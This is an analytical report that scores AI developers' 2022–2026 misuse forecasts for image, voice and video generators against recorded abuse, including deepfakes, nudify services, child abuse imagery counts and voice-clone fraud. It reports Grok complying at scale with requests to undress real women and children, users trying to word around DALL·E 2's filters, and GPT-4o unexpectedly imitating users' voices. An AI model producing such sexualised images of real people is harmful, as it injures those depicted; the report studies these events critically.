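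Saharia and colleagues explained their decision to withhold Imagen mostly by pointing to its training data. Part of the data came from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They had filtered some of their data, but they judged from the audit that Imagen was unsuitable for public use. Their small internal tests also suggested that the model tended to generate people with lighter skin and to reproduce Western gender stereotypes about jobs.

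They also gave Imagen's trouble with drawing people as a reason. They had shown raters a generated picture next to a real photograph and asked which looked more real. Raters would pick a perfect generator's picture half the time. They picked Imagen's in 39.5 percent of the comparisons, and in 43.9 percent once the researchers removed pictures of people. This weakness made Imagen less useful for faking photographs of a real person, but a forecast of misuse that relied on it would soon have gone out of date, since developers were trying to fix it.

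Google's warning about Imagen itself can't be checked against what happened, because Google never released that version to the public. Google's decision to withhold it did little to slow the technology's spread. Three months later, anyone with a good graphics card could download a similar model from a start-up.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model on 22 August 2022. The company had planned to give the weights to approved applicants first, but somebody leaked them a few days before the release.

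Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two precautions. The licence made users responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The software also included a classifier that removed undesirable pictures, but users could easily adjust its settings. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. Hany Farid, who specialises in detecting fake images at the University of California, Berkeley, told KQED that his team had a copy running within an hour and that it had "zero guardrails". That is slightly unfair, since the release did include a filter, but users who wanted the pictures it blocked could switch it off.

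People began misusing it almost at once. In an essay from later in 2022, *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew reported that Reddit had already closed several forums for AI-made pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate media. They also pointed out that a user could adapt the model to a particular person with only a few pictures of them.

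Casper and colleagues blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI. They argued that OpenAI had proved such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked, and that less than five months later the public had an unguarded equivalent. They also complained that OpenAI's risk document mentioned the danger from imitators only cursorily. This criticism went too far, because in the sentence Vox quoted, OpenAI warned about exactly that kind of response. But the warning was vague, and OpenAI did not say that a rival would give away a comparable model or that this could happen within months.

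It is also hard to know how much the demonstration contributed. According to Casper and colleagues, Stability AI confirmed that DALL·E 2 had been a principal inspiration. The Washington Post, as reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, wrote that DALL·E had "triggered an explosion of text-to-image generators". However, academic researchers had already published latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021. Google presented Imagen only weeks after DALL·E 2, so it must have been working on the model already. DALL·E 2 probably brought forward some investment and publicity in a race that had already begun. OpenAI correctly forecast that others would invest more, but this doesn't show that they did so because of OpenAI.

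### How well DALL·E 2's own safeguards worked

There is a good case that OpenAI prevented the misuse it feared on its own product. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data so that the model would learn less about them. Filters checked both the written request and the finished picture. OpenAI also tried to stop the model from producing realistic faces of real people, and it suspended users who kept making suspicious requests.

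Access grew slowly at first. About 400 people could use the model in the early weeks. In May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 more each week. By then users had made over three million images, with a low rate of reported violations. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in late September.

Casper and colleagues, who were otherwise harsh critics of the company, thought these measures had been very successful. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting DALL·E 2 to produce particularly offensive material. They had read Reddit posts by users who tried to get pornography out of it with clever wording, failed, and often lost their accounts.

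This is better evidence of a self-defeating forecast than most, since OpenAI acted on its warning and some people tried to commit the abuse and were stopped. But the evidence is anecdotal, and people who succeeded had reason to keep quiet. From August, somebody who wanted a sexual fake could also use Stable Diffusion instead of fighting OpenAI's filters, so the availability of alternatives may explain the low level of DALL·E 2 abuse after that date as much as the safeguards do.

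A clean record for DALL·E 2 can overstate how much safer the public was, because people could turn to other programs. If 100 people gave up on DALL·E 2 and 80 of them made the same pictures with another program, the safeguards prevented 20 cases. Nobody has measured the real proportion who switched, but it is unlikely to be 100 percent, because installing a model takes more effort than typing into a website.

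### False news pictures in 2023

The disinformation that OpenAI had warned of reached a mass audience in the spring of 2023. In March, pictures spread of Donald Trump struggling with police officers arresting him, and of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. Both were made with Midjourney, a commercial image service. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, had made the Trump pictures and said so when he posted them, but others shared them without the explanation. On 22 May a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, and American share prices dipped briefly before officials denied the story.

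The Pentagon picture resembles the example of burning buildings from a year earlier, so the warning was right about the kind of harm. However, the damage in these cases was small. Officials and journalists corrected the Pentagon story within hours, and the picture of the Pope started as a joke. The warning included no threshold for serious disinformation, so the events of 2023 could support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view.

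### Nudify services

"Nudify" services take a photograph of a clothed person and return a fake nude. They existed before DALL·E 2, and Kapoor and colleagues described one that ran as a Telegram bot. Casper and colleagues cited an estimate that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that nearly all of these showed women. From that base rate, a forecaster in April 2022 could have expected sexual abuse of women to be the most common harm. OpenAI named explicit content and harassment as risks but did not rank them above disinformation.

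The new models made this abuse easier, but how much easier is disputed. Casper and colleagues argued that earlier methods, including nudifying apps, required time, skill or a lot of data on the victim. The Telegram bot is a strong counterexample, since its many users cannot all have been experts. A more defensible claim is that open models improved the results and gave anyone who wanted to sell such a service a free component to build on. Marchal and colleagues found press reports of this kind of trade from 2023 and early 2024.

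By 2025 the IWF was describing nudifying tools as widely available and needing minimal effort. The British government has moved to ban them. The IWF particularly feared that extortion gangs, who already threaten young people with real pictures, would use the tools to make compromising pictures of anybody. Later data can check this forecast.

### Counting synthetic child abuse imagery

The IWF began monitoring AI-generated child abuse imagery in early 2023. Its figures are the best available series on the scale of any image misuse, because analysts assess each item against British law. They have come out in several publications, and together they give this picture:

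| Period | Still images | Videos | Reports containing such material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,030 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

The 2024 total of about 7,040 AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos is calculated from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), which gives 8,029 for 2025, a rise of 14 percent. Only 13 of the 2024 items were videos. For 2025, The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported an early count of 3,440 videos, and YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) gives the later count of 3,443. The numbers of reports come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

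In 2025 the number of reports rose by 154 percent and the number of videos grew about 265-fold, but the total number of items rose by only 14 percent and still images fell by roughly a third. A 2024 forecast that synthetic abuse images would "increase sharply" would therefore have been right about videos but wrong about still images. Forecasters of scale need to specify what they are counting, such as reports, still images or videos.

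The fall in still images reversed in the first half of 2026, when the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* reported more images than in the whole of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gave the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. Using the annual total of 4,586 would make the rise 38 percent instead of 40. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600 images, also well above that of 2024.

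The number of images also differs from the number of offenders or victims. The IWF notes that one creator may produce a large set showing the same child, so a few prolific people can change the annual total. That may partly explain why the number of still images fell and then rose again, although the IWF has not said so. AI images made up only 1 percent of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded in 2025. Even this small share can harm children, since the images often draw on pictures of real victims.

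Figures from Report Remove, a British service that lets children report sexual images of themselves, come closer to counting victims. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes a growing number of children who say the picture is fake or altered. There were 397 such reports in 2025 and already 420 in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Guardian. Both figures are probably far below the real number, because a child has to know about the picture, know about the service and be willing to use it.

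Fawzi's list of six risks did not name child abuse material, though such material clearly falls under explicit content and exploitation. OpenAI therefore deserves credit for anticipating the broad kind of harm, but nobody could have predicted the demand on hotlines from its headings.

### The Grok episode

The largest known case of image misuse involved Grok, a mainstream chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users of X could reply to a photograph someone else had posted and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would publish the result in the same conversation. In late December 2025, X also added a button for editing pictures. Neither method required the consent of the person pictured. Thousands of users asked Grok to put women, and in some cases children, into bikinis, underwear or transparent clothes, and it often complied.

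The researcher Genevieve Oh examined what Grok posted over 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or showed people undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January. Scaling up from that sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images in those eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

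At Oh's hourly rate, eleven days would produce about 1.8 million images. The two estimates are of the same order despite their different methods, which is reassuring. The estimate for children is much less certain because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

Both totals also depend on a broad definition. "Sexualised" included images of people in swimwear or underwear, and the Center saw the images but not the requests behind them, so it could not tell altered photographs of real women from images of invented people. The number of victims must be lower than three million. Because the definition is so broad, the 23,000 images also cannot be compared with the IWF's annual count, which covers only material that is criminal under British law.

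On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics objected that this turned the abuse into a paid feature. On 14 January the company said it would stop Grok on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

Governments had begun to act by then. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general started an inquiry two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January.

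In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's image and video tool a "spicy" setting for sexual content, and a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked American regulators to investigate it because of the danger of non-consensual imagery. The coalition correctly identified the company and the kind of harm about four months before the harm occurred. Its prediction was easier to make than OpenAI's in 2022, because the product was already on sale and xAI was advertising how permissive it was.

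OpenAI, a competitor, had given a more general warning in March 2025. It wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) that, without safety controls, the model could make or edit photographs in ways that harm the people shown in them. Nine months later, this happened on a very large scale on another company's service.

### Scoring the 2022 forecast

OpenAI's document is the fullest of the early forecasts, so it is the best one to score on all five points.

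| Point | OpenAI's warning in 2022 | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Explicit content, harassment, disinformation | All of these, with sexual abuse the best documented | Right, but unranked |
| Who does it | No particular group | Ordinary users, and businesses selling fake nudes | Hardly a forecast |
| Tool | DALL·E 2, and related technology that others might fund | Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, nudify services, Grok | Partly right |
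| Scale | No number | From a few widely shared fakes to millions of Grok images | No forecast |
| When | No date | An open-weight rival within five months | No forecast |

Developers named the harms correctly. The headings from 2022 cover almost everything that later made news, though they were so broad that this is only a modest achievement. It is less clear that developers got the tool and the scale wrong.

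OpenAI wrote mainly about its own model, which was its job, and most of the recorded abuse happened with other tools. It had not overlooked those tools altogether, since it expected others to invest in the technology. The abuse also depended less on whether a model's weights were open than on how much the product allowed. Midjourney and Grok were both closed services whose owners could have blocked the pictures. Open weights matter because nobody can withdraw them once people have copies, whereas xAI could change Grok's behaviour in a day when it chose to.

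The evidence is also biased toward tools whose output is public. Grok posted its pictures publicly under its own name, so researchers could count them. Images made with Stable Diffusion on a home computer leave no such record, and the hotline totals do not separate images by product. The relative contribution of open models and commercial services is therefore unknown, and Grok is prominent partly because its output was easy to see.

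OpenAI was at fault for not estimating the scale of misuse. If it had expected millions of women to be digitally undressed, or thousands of abuse videos a year, it would have had reason in 2022 to press for hotline funding and new laws as well as better filters on its own site. Britain has only recently announced plans to let designated bodies test whether AI models can produce sexual images of children, and the IWF points out that companies still have no legal duty to run such tests before release.

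### The warning for ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's more recent warnings are narrower. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* singles out greater realism as the new danger compared with the previous version, Images 2.0. Without safeguards, the company says, this could allow "more convincing deepfakes", including political and sexual images of real people. The model is also better at keeping the details of a photograph while changing its setting or style, which helps people make both honest edits and fakes.

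The safeguards are more elaborate than those of 2022. One model checks each request before the image is generated, and another examines uploaded pictures and the finished image. In OpenAI's tests, about 1 percent of requests chosen to cause trouble still produced a forbidden image. The company also adds an invisible watermark and a label in the file to show where an image came from. It says it now judges its safeguards more by the real harm an output could do and less by whether the output matches a list of banned categories, a sensible change given the earlier record.

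As a forecast, though, the warning has the same weakness as the one for DALL·E 2. OpenAI named a kind of harm and made it conditional on the absence of safeguards, so it can credit the safeguards if few such deepfakes come from ChatGPT, or say it gave notice if many do.

The evidence on misuse since then does not show which of these is right. Children's reports to Report Remove have risen, and they concern the harm that OpenAI described, altered pictures of real people, but the published totals do not identify the software used. Watermarks could help if hotlines and platforms checked reported images for them and published the results. A missing watermark would prove little, because the image could have come from another generator, but a count of the marked images would give a minimum for the abuse that got past the safeguards.

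## Voice cloning: what was foreseen and what followed

By mid-2023, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI had each built a model that could copy a stranger's voice, but none had let the public use it for that purpose. ElevenLabs, a start-up, had released a comparable tool to the public in January 2023. The recorded abuse of voice cloning therefore comes from other companies' products, and it provides a test of what the three larger companies feared.

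### Why a few seconds of audio are enough

A voice-cloning model takes a short recording of a person and a written text, and produces audio of the text in that person's voice. A short recording is enough because the model has already learned from a large amount of other people's speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes VALL-E, a Microsoft model that needs only three seconds. Microsoft trained it on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people, hundreds of times as much speech as earlier systems had used.

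A separate program divides each second of sound into 75 slices and turns each slice into eight numbered codes, so a three-second recording becomes 1,800 codes. VALL-E then works much like a language model predicting the next word. It receives the codes of the recording and the speech sounds of the new text, and predicts which codes would plausibly come next. A plausible continuation has to be in the same voice, so VALL-E can imitate a new speaker without retraining. It also carried over the speaker's emotion and the echo of the room.

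VALL-E sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words, and it performed less well on accented speech. In one test, listeners rated its speech 3.81 on a five-point scale for similarity to the speaker, against 4.29 for real recordings. About a year and a half later, in *VALL-E 2* (2024), Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E's successor as the first such system to reach "human parity".

### The warnings from Microsoft and Meta

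Wang and colleagues described the dangers of VALL-E in one sentence, writing that people might misuse it for "spoofing voice identification or impersonating a specific speaker". They also suggested building a detector for synthetic speech. The warning was useful because it named a particular target, systems that recognise customers by their voices. Microsoft did not release the model.

In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a stronger model than Microsoft's VALL-E. Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) reported that it got 1.9 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.9 percent for VALL-E, came closer to the speaker's voice and ran up to 20 times faster. Meta did not release the model or its code to the public, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, but its warning was vaguer than Microsoft's. The Independent noted that the company referred to "misuse and unintended harm" without identifying any specific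 harm. Meta could have drawn on existing examples, since scenarios for financial deepfakes had covered cloned voices in 2020.

Both companies withheld their models but published their methods. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes VALL-E as the pioneer of a family of systems that turn speech into codes and predict them in the same way. Microsoft's decision to withhold VALL-E kept a finished tool away from amateurs, but it can't have done much to hold back a competent developer with enough computing power.

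### Voice Engine, a forecast that OpenAI acted on

Voice Engine, which OpenAI built in late 2022, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles the speaker in an audio sample. OpenAI has used it for ChatGPT's spoken replies since September 2023. Two months later, the company offered developers six preset voices, each based on a sample from a professional actor. It withheld the option for users to supply their own samples.

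OpenAI gave a few partners that option in late 2023. They included an education company, a video translation service and a hospital group, whose doctors used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour. OpenAI required partners to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. It also barred them from building anything that let individual users create their own voices. The preview could show useful applications of the model, but it revealed very little about how anonymous members of the public would use it.

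OpenAI's post of March 2024 is surprisingly thin on harms. The company wrote of "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year", and readers have to infer most of the rest from its rules and advice. It banned impersonation without consent. It said that any wide release should come with a check that the speaker had agreed, and with a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also urged four changes in society:

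- Banks should phase out voice login. Here OpenAI was behind events. In early 2023 a Vice reporter had got into his own bank account with an ElevenLabs clone of his voice, and in May of that year Recorded Future (2023), a security company, wrote that cloning could defeat voice-based login.
- Governments should explore policies to protect people's voices. The US Federal Communications Commission had already made AI voices in automated calls illegal in February 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. A Berlin court ruled in August 2025 that copying a voice without permission can create legal liability.
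- The public should learn what AI can do, including how it can deceive. American agencies now run campaigns about impostors and deepfakes.
- Developers should adopt ways of tracing where audio and video come from. OpenAI watermarks Voice Engine's output, but a watermark is of no use to somebody listening on an ordinary telephone.

OpenAI has since loosened its restrictions slightly. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced wider access to Custom Voices, limited to "eligible customers". In September 2026, businesses still had to apply through the sales department for a custom voice, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Neither announcement used the name Voice Engine. Four years after building the model, OpenAI sells cloned voices to approved companies but not to ordinary users.

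### What people did with the tools on sale

ElevenLabs opened its beta on 23 January 2023, according to Gizmodo. Users could clone a voice for free from a small sample. By 29 January, members of the web forum 4chan were posting clips in which celebrities seemed to voice racist and other abuse. Vice, which broke the story, found imitations of the podcaster Joe Rogan, the commentator Ben Shapiro and the actress Emma Watson. The company admitted to a "crazy weekend", according to AFP's *AI voice tool 'misused' as deepfakes flood web forum* (2023).

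By 1 February, ElevenLabs had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, launch a detector, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). These restrictions came nine days after the open beta began. A forecaster could have recommended them beforehand, because people had already misused image generators in much the same way.

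The best-known political case came a year later. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs' software and finished in less than twenty minutes. Biden won easily, so the call probably had little effect on the result, but the ban on AI voices in automated calls followed within weeks.

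In 2025 impostors targeted a smaller, more powerful group. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists a May alert about a campaign in which criminals posed as senior American officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. That summer the State Department warned its diplomats that somebody had imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. OpenAI's no-go list would address this kind of abuse only on services that chose to have one.

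### Fraud: the official figures

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first counted complaints that mention AI in its report for 2025. The percentages below are shares of each row's total.

| Type of crime | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | 22,364 (2.2%) | $893 million (4.3%) |
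| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | 4,356 (6.0%) | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 (2.7%) | $19 million (2.0%) |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 (0.8%) | $7 million (0.9%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | 135 (0.5%) | $30 million (1.0%) |

None of these columns measures voice cloning separately. "AI" here includes fake profiles, chatbot scripts and well-written emails as well as synthetic speech. The closest figure is the FBI's estimate for "distress" scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these in 2025, about 0.6 percent of the losses linked to AI and 0.02 percent of all reported losses. That total may include some calls in which a human actor supplied the voice.

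The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has larger totals and even less detail. It reported that people lost about $16 billion to fraud in 2025, including $3.5 billion to impostors, but did not report how much of this involved synthetic voices. Losses to impostors were nearly three times as high as in 2020, which is weak evidence about cloning because the comparison starts more than two years before ElevenLabs' beta. Reports of government impostors grew by 40 percent in 2025. In a separate notice to consumers, the FTC attributed part of that growth to text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice.

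More than half of the impostor losses, about $1.9 billion, went to people posing as businesses or government agencies. The developers' warnings focused on copying a particular person's voice, but a caller pretending to be from a bank's fraud department can use any natural-sounding preset voice, because the victim doesn't expect to recognize it. Restricting custom voices protects people from callers who imitate a relative, but it doesn't prevent this kind of fraud. OpenAI now sells a model that can hold telephone conversations for five cents a minute, excluding the cost of the model that handles the reasoning.

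### Why voice fraud is so hard to count

A hotline analyst can examine an abusive image long after someone made it, but a phone call usually leaves no recording, so investigators have only the victim's memory of a voice heard under stress. The phone company can confirm that the call took place but not whether a person or a program was speaking.

According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the FBI labelled a complaint as AI-related only when the complainant mentioned AI. Its count therefore depends on what victims believe, and the most convincing clones are the most likely to be left out. The FBI itself concluded from the gap between AI-linked and total investment losses that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

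Conversely, a victim who reads about voice cloning after a scam call may well report that AI was used when it was not. Callers were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice, because a bad line and some sobbing are often enough to fool people. Nobody knows how many of these mistaken reports there are, but they are probably fewer than the frauds that go unnoticed.

Many victims never report their losses. Lois Greisman of the FTC called reported losses a fraction of the real ones, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. To correct for this, the Consumer Federation of America estimated losses of $148.2 billion for all online crime in 2025 and $6.3 billion for fraud using AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Each estimate is about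 seven times the corresponding FBI figure, so the group seems to have applied the same multiplier to both. That would account for victims who don't report a fraud, but not for those who report one without realizing it involved AI.

If someone had forecast in 2023 that Americans would lose more than $100 million to cloned voices in 2025, the published data would not show whether the forecast was right or badly wrong. The official figure for losses to distress scams is about $5 million, while the $893 million in losses linked to AI includes an unknown amount from voice cloning. The FBI could narrow the range cheaply by calling back a random sample of people who reported telephone fraud, asking whether the caller had sounded like somebody they knew, and testing any voicemails they had kept.

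### GPT-4o and live conversation

GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, can listen and reply aloud about as fast as a person. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested it from March to June. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, describes the risks much more fully than the Voice Engine post does.

The main concern with GPT-4o's voice feature was "unauthorized voice generation". OpenAI wrote that fraud and false information might increase if users could upload a clip of somebody and ask for speech in that person's voice. In rare cases during testing, the model also unexpectedly began imitating the user's own voice. OpenAI limited GPT-4o to preset voices and added a second program that checks the output and ends the conversation if the voice changes. In the company's tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, and about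 4 percent of its alarms in English were false.

Red teamers also worried that conspiracy theories would be more persuasive when spoken with feeling. OpenAI tested political persuasion on more than 3,800 people. Audio clips from the model shifted opinions 78 percent as much as clips recorded by humans, and conversations with it 65 percent as much as conversations with people. The company rated the risk from voice as low. That rating seems fair for political argument, but it has little bearing on fraud, where the victim is persuaded mainly by who seems to be calling.

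The card also warned about emotional reliance. Some testers spoke to the model as if they had bonded with it, saying things such as "This is our last day together", and OpenAI said it would study this over longer periods. Emotional reliance is not misuse, but the forecast has held up reasonably well. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) includes a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. The effects of voice itself were mixed. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites research in which synthetic speech felt more like dealing with a person than text did, even when people knew it was artificial, but describes the evidence on psychological effects as early.

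The most public dispute over GPT-4o's voice began in May 2024, three months before the card came out. When OpenAI demonstrated the model, many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, resembled Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down the company's invitation to provide a voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky but maintained that the voice belonged to another actress. It later wrote that it had chosen its voices through a casting process that began in May 2023, with professional actors and talent agencies.

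The safeguards in the system card would not have prevented this dispute, because the program that monitors GPT-4o's output checks whether the model is using an approved voice, and Sky was one. The no-go list that OpenAI had recommended two months earlier was more relevant. If OpenAI had compared its own preset voices with those of famous people, it might have noticed the resemblance before its audience did.

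### Scoring the voice forecasts

The table combines the warnings for VALL-E, Voice Engine and GPT-4o. It omits Voicebox because Meta named no specific harm that could be checked against later events.

| Point | What the developers wrote | What followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Impersonation, spoofed voice login, fraud, false information, emotional reliance | Hateful celebrity clips, a fake presidential call, impostors posing as officials, family-emergency scams | Right in outline |
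| Who does it | Nobody in particular | Forum users, a political consultant, fraudsters | No forecast |
| Tool | Mainly their own models | ElevenLabs in the early cases, usually unknown in fraud | Right technology, wrong product |
| Scale | No number | Unknown | No forecast, and no outcome to score it against |
| When | OpenAI mentioned an election year | Abuse within a week of ElevenLabs' beta, and the Biden call in January 2024 | OpenAI's warning came after the event |

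Microsoft's researchers did best at forecasting misuse. They named voice identification as a target in January 2023, within weeks of a journalist showing that it could be beaten. OpenAI wrote more and had better information, but it published its concerns about elections and banks after both had become news. The developers also failed to foresee that the first abusers would want to make celebrities sound like bigots to amuse a web forum, though the phrase "impersonating a specific speaker" is broad enough to cover this. The headings for DALL·E 2 were similarly broad for images.

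### What withholding the models achieved

The case for withholding Voice Engine looks weak at first when judged by marginal risk. ElevenLabs had been selling cloned voices for more than a year when OpenAI announced its preview, so a determined fraudster whom OpenAI turned away could quickly go elsewhere.

The casual abusers on 4chan used a tool that was free and required no skill. ElevenLabs responded by removing custom voices from free accounts, assuming that a small obstacle would deter many of them. ChatGPT had a far larger audience than ElevenLabs. If OpenAI had offered cloning to all those users, some who would never have opened an account with a specialist company would surely have used it to mock a classmate or harass a former partner. OpenAI's caution probably prevented some abuse of this kind and very little organised fraud, though nobody has measured either effect.

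Withholding the model also limited who could benefit from it. Patients who had lost their voices, for example, could use it to regain a voice only through OpenAI's chosen partners.

OpenAI's defenders can argue that the delay gave banks and regulators time to prepare. The company used some of that time to show the model to senior policymakers in several countries, starting in the summer of 2023, and to discuss the risks with them. In a March 2024 post, it told banks to phase out voice login. Early notice helps because a bank needs at least several months to change its systems and retrain its customers.

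But one company's delay gives people more time to prepare only if its competitors also wait. Banks that relied on voice login were exposed from January 2023, regardless of what OpenAI did. American regulators banned AI voices in automated calls just after the fake Biden call, which suggests that a real incident influenced them more than private demonstrations had. OpenAI has offered no evidence that banks changed their systems because of its advice, and Salama did not mention the subject again when announcing wider access to custom voices in 2025.

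OpenAI waited about fifteen months after building the model before it publicly told banks to stop using voice login. It could have published the warning at the start of 2023 without releasing the model, which would have given banks another year to act.

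## Video generators: what was foreseen and what followed

OpenAI never let the general public clone voices with Voice Engine, but it did release two video generators, Sora in December 2024 and Sora 2 in September 2025, and it wrote about the risks of both. Most of the recorded abuse of image and voice models happened on products whose makers had not published warnings. But people abused Sora 2 publicly in OpenAI's own app from the first day, so the launch documents can be compared directly with the outcome.

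### The first Sora

Sora made silent clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI began its system card with the risks of misuse of people's likeness, misleading video and explicit video. It was most cautious about uploads showing real people, which it limited to a pilot that excluded pictures of minors. Testing had shown that someone could start with a harmless picture and edit it into sexual, violent or deepfake material.

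Before Sora made a video, a language model rewrote the request to remove the names of public figures, describe branded objects in general terms and avoid the style of living artists. A separate filter looked for requests for deceptive election videos, such as scenes of officials breaking the law. In a test on about 500 invented requests, it caught 98 percent of the deceptive ones. Videos had a visible watermark by default, but paying users could download copies without it, because artists had said it interfered with their work.

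OpenAI also described a problem that no filter could solve, and this proved to be the most accurate warning in either Sora card. A protest scene may be legitimate in a film, but it becomes disinformation when someone presents it as news. The company wrote that preventing every such case was neither practical nor advisable.

The first Sora caused far less outcry than Sora 2. OpenAI's safeguards may partly explain this, but the first Sora's clips also had no sound and looked less real, and OpenAI had not yet built an app for sharing them. The milder reaction is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked.

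### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, its most formal risk assessment, to decide whether a new model could cause severe harm. When OpenAI assessed the first Sora, the framework tracked four types of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI had no evidence that Sora posed a significant risk in the last three, but wrote that it could create a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information).

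Four months later, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion had failed to meet.

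These criteria suit rare disasters better than common harms that add up, so most media misuse would not easily meet them. A sexual deepfake is plausible, and its victim may never be able to get it off the internet. But people could make such fakes before the latest model came out, so the harm is hardly net new, and a company looking for catastrophes may not consider an injury to one person severe.

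Outsiders noticed the change immediately. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or cover it in its usage rules. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that persuasion was no longer even a "research category", OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that don't yet qualify for tracking.

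The change matters for forecasting because tracking a risk requires OpenAI to judge a model's risk level before release. If a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it, and a group of internal safety leaders reviews them. Outsiders can later ask whether the company assigned the right level. For an untracked risk, OpenAI can still publish a warning and test its filters, but it assigns no level for outsiders to question.

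OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists more convincing political and sexual deepfakes as a new challenge, as does the card for Images 2.5 from the same year. However, OpenAI formally assessed severe risks only in its three tracked categories. It asked a bioweapons expert whether the model's infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances such as toxins. In a few cases the expert thought they could, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability. It made no comparable assessment of how much harm the deepfakes might do, although people have long used image generators for sexual abuse and there is no record of their use in biological attacks.

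OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk and mentions election interference and influence operations. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other systemic risks before deployment. For manipulation, it says its approach is still at an early stage and that monitoring after deployment often works better than testing beforehand.

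Whether a fake video changes anybody's mind depends on who sees it, when, and who shared it, and a laboratory test can't reproduce those conditions. That is a sound argument for monitoring, but monitoring can only find misuse that has already begun. Before each release, OpenAI could also write down how many influence operations it expects to find, and compare that number with the count a year later.

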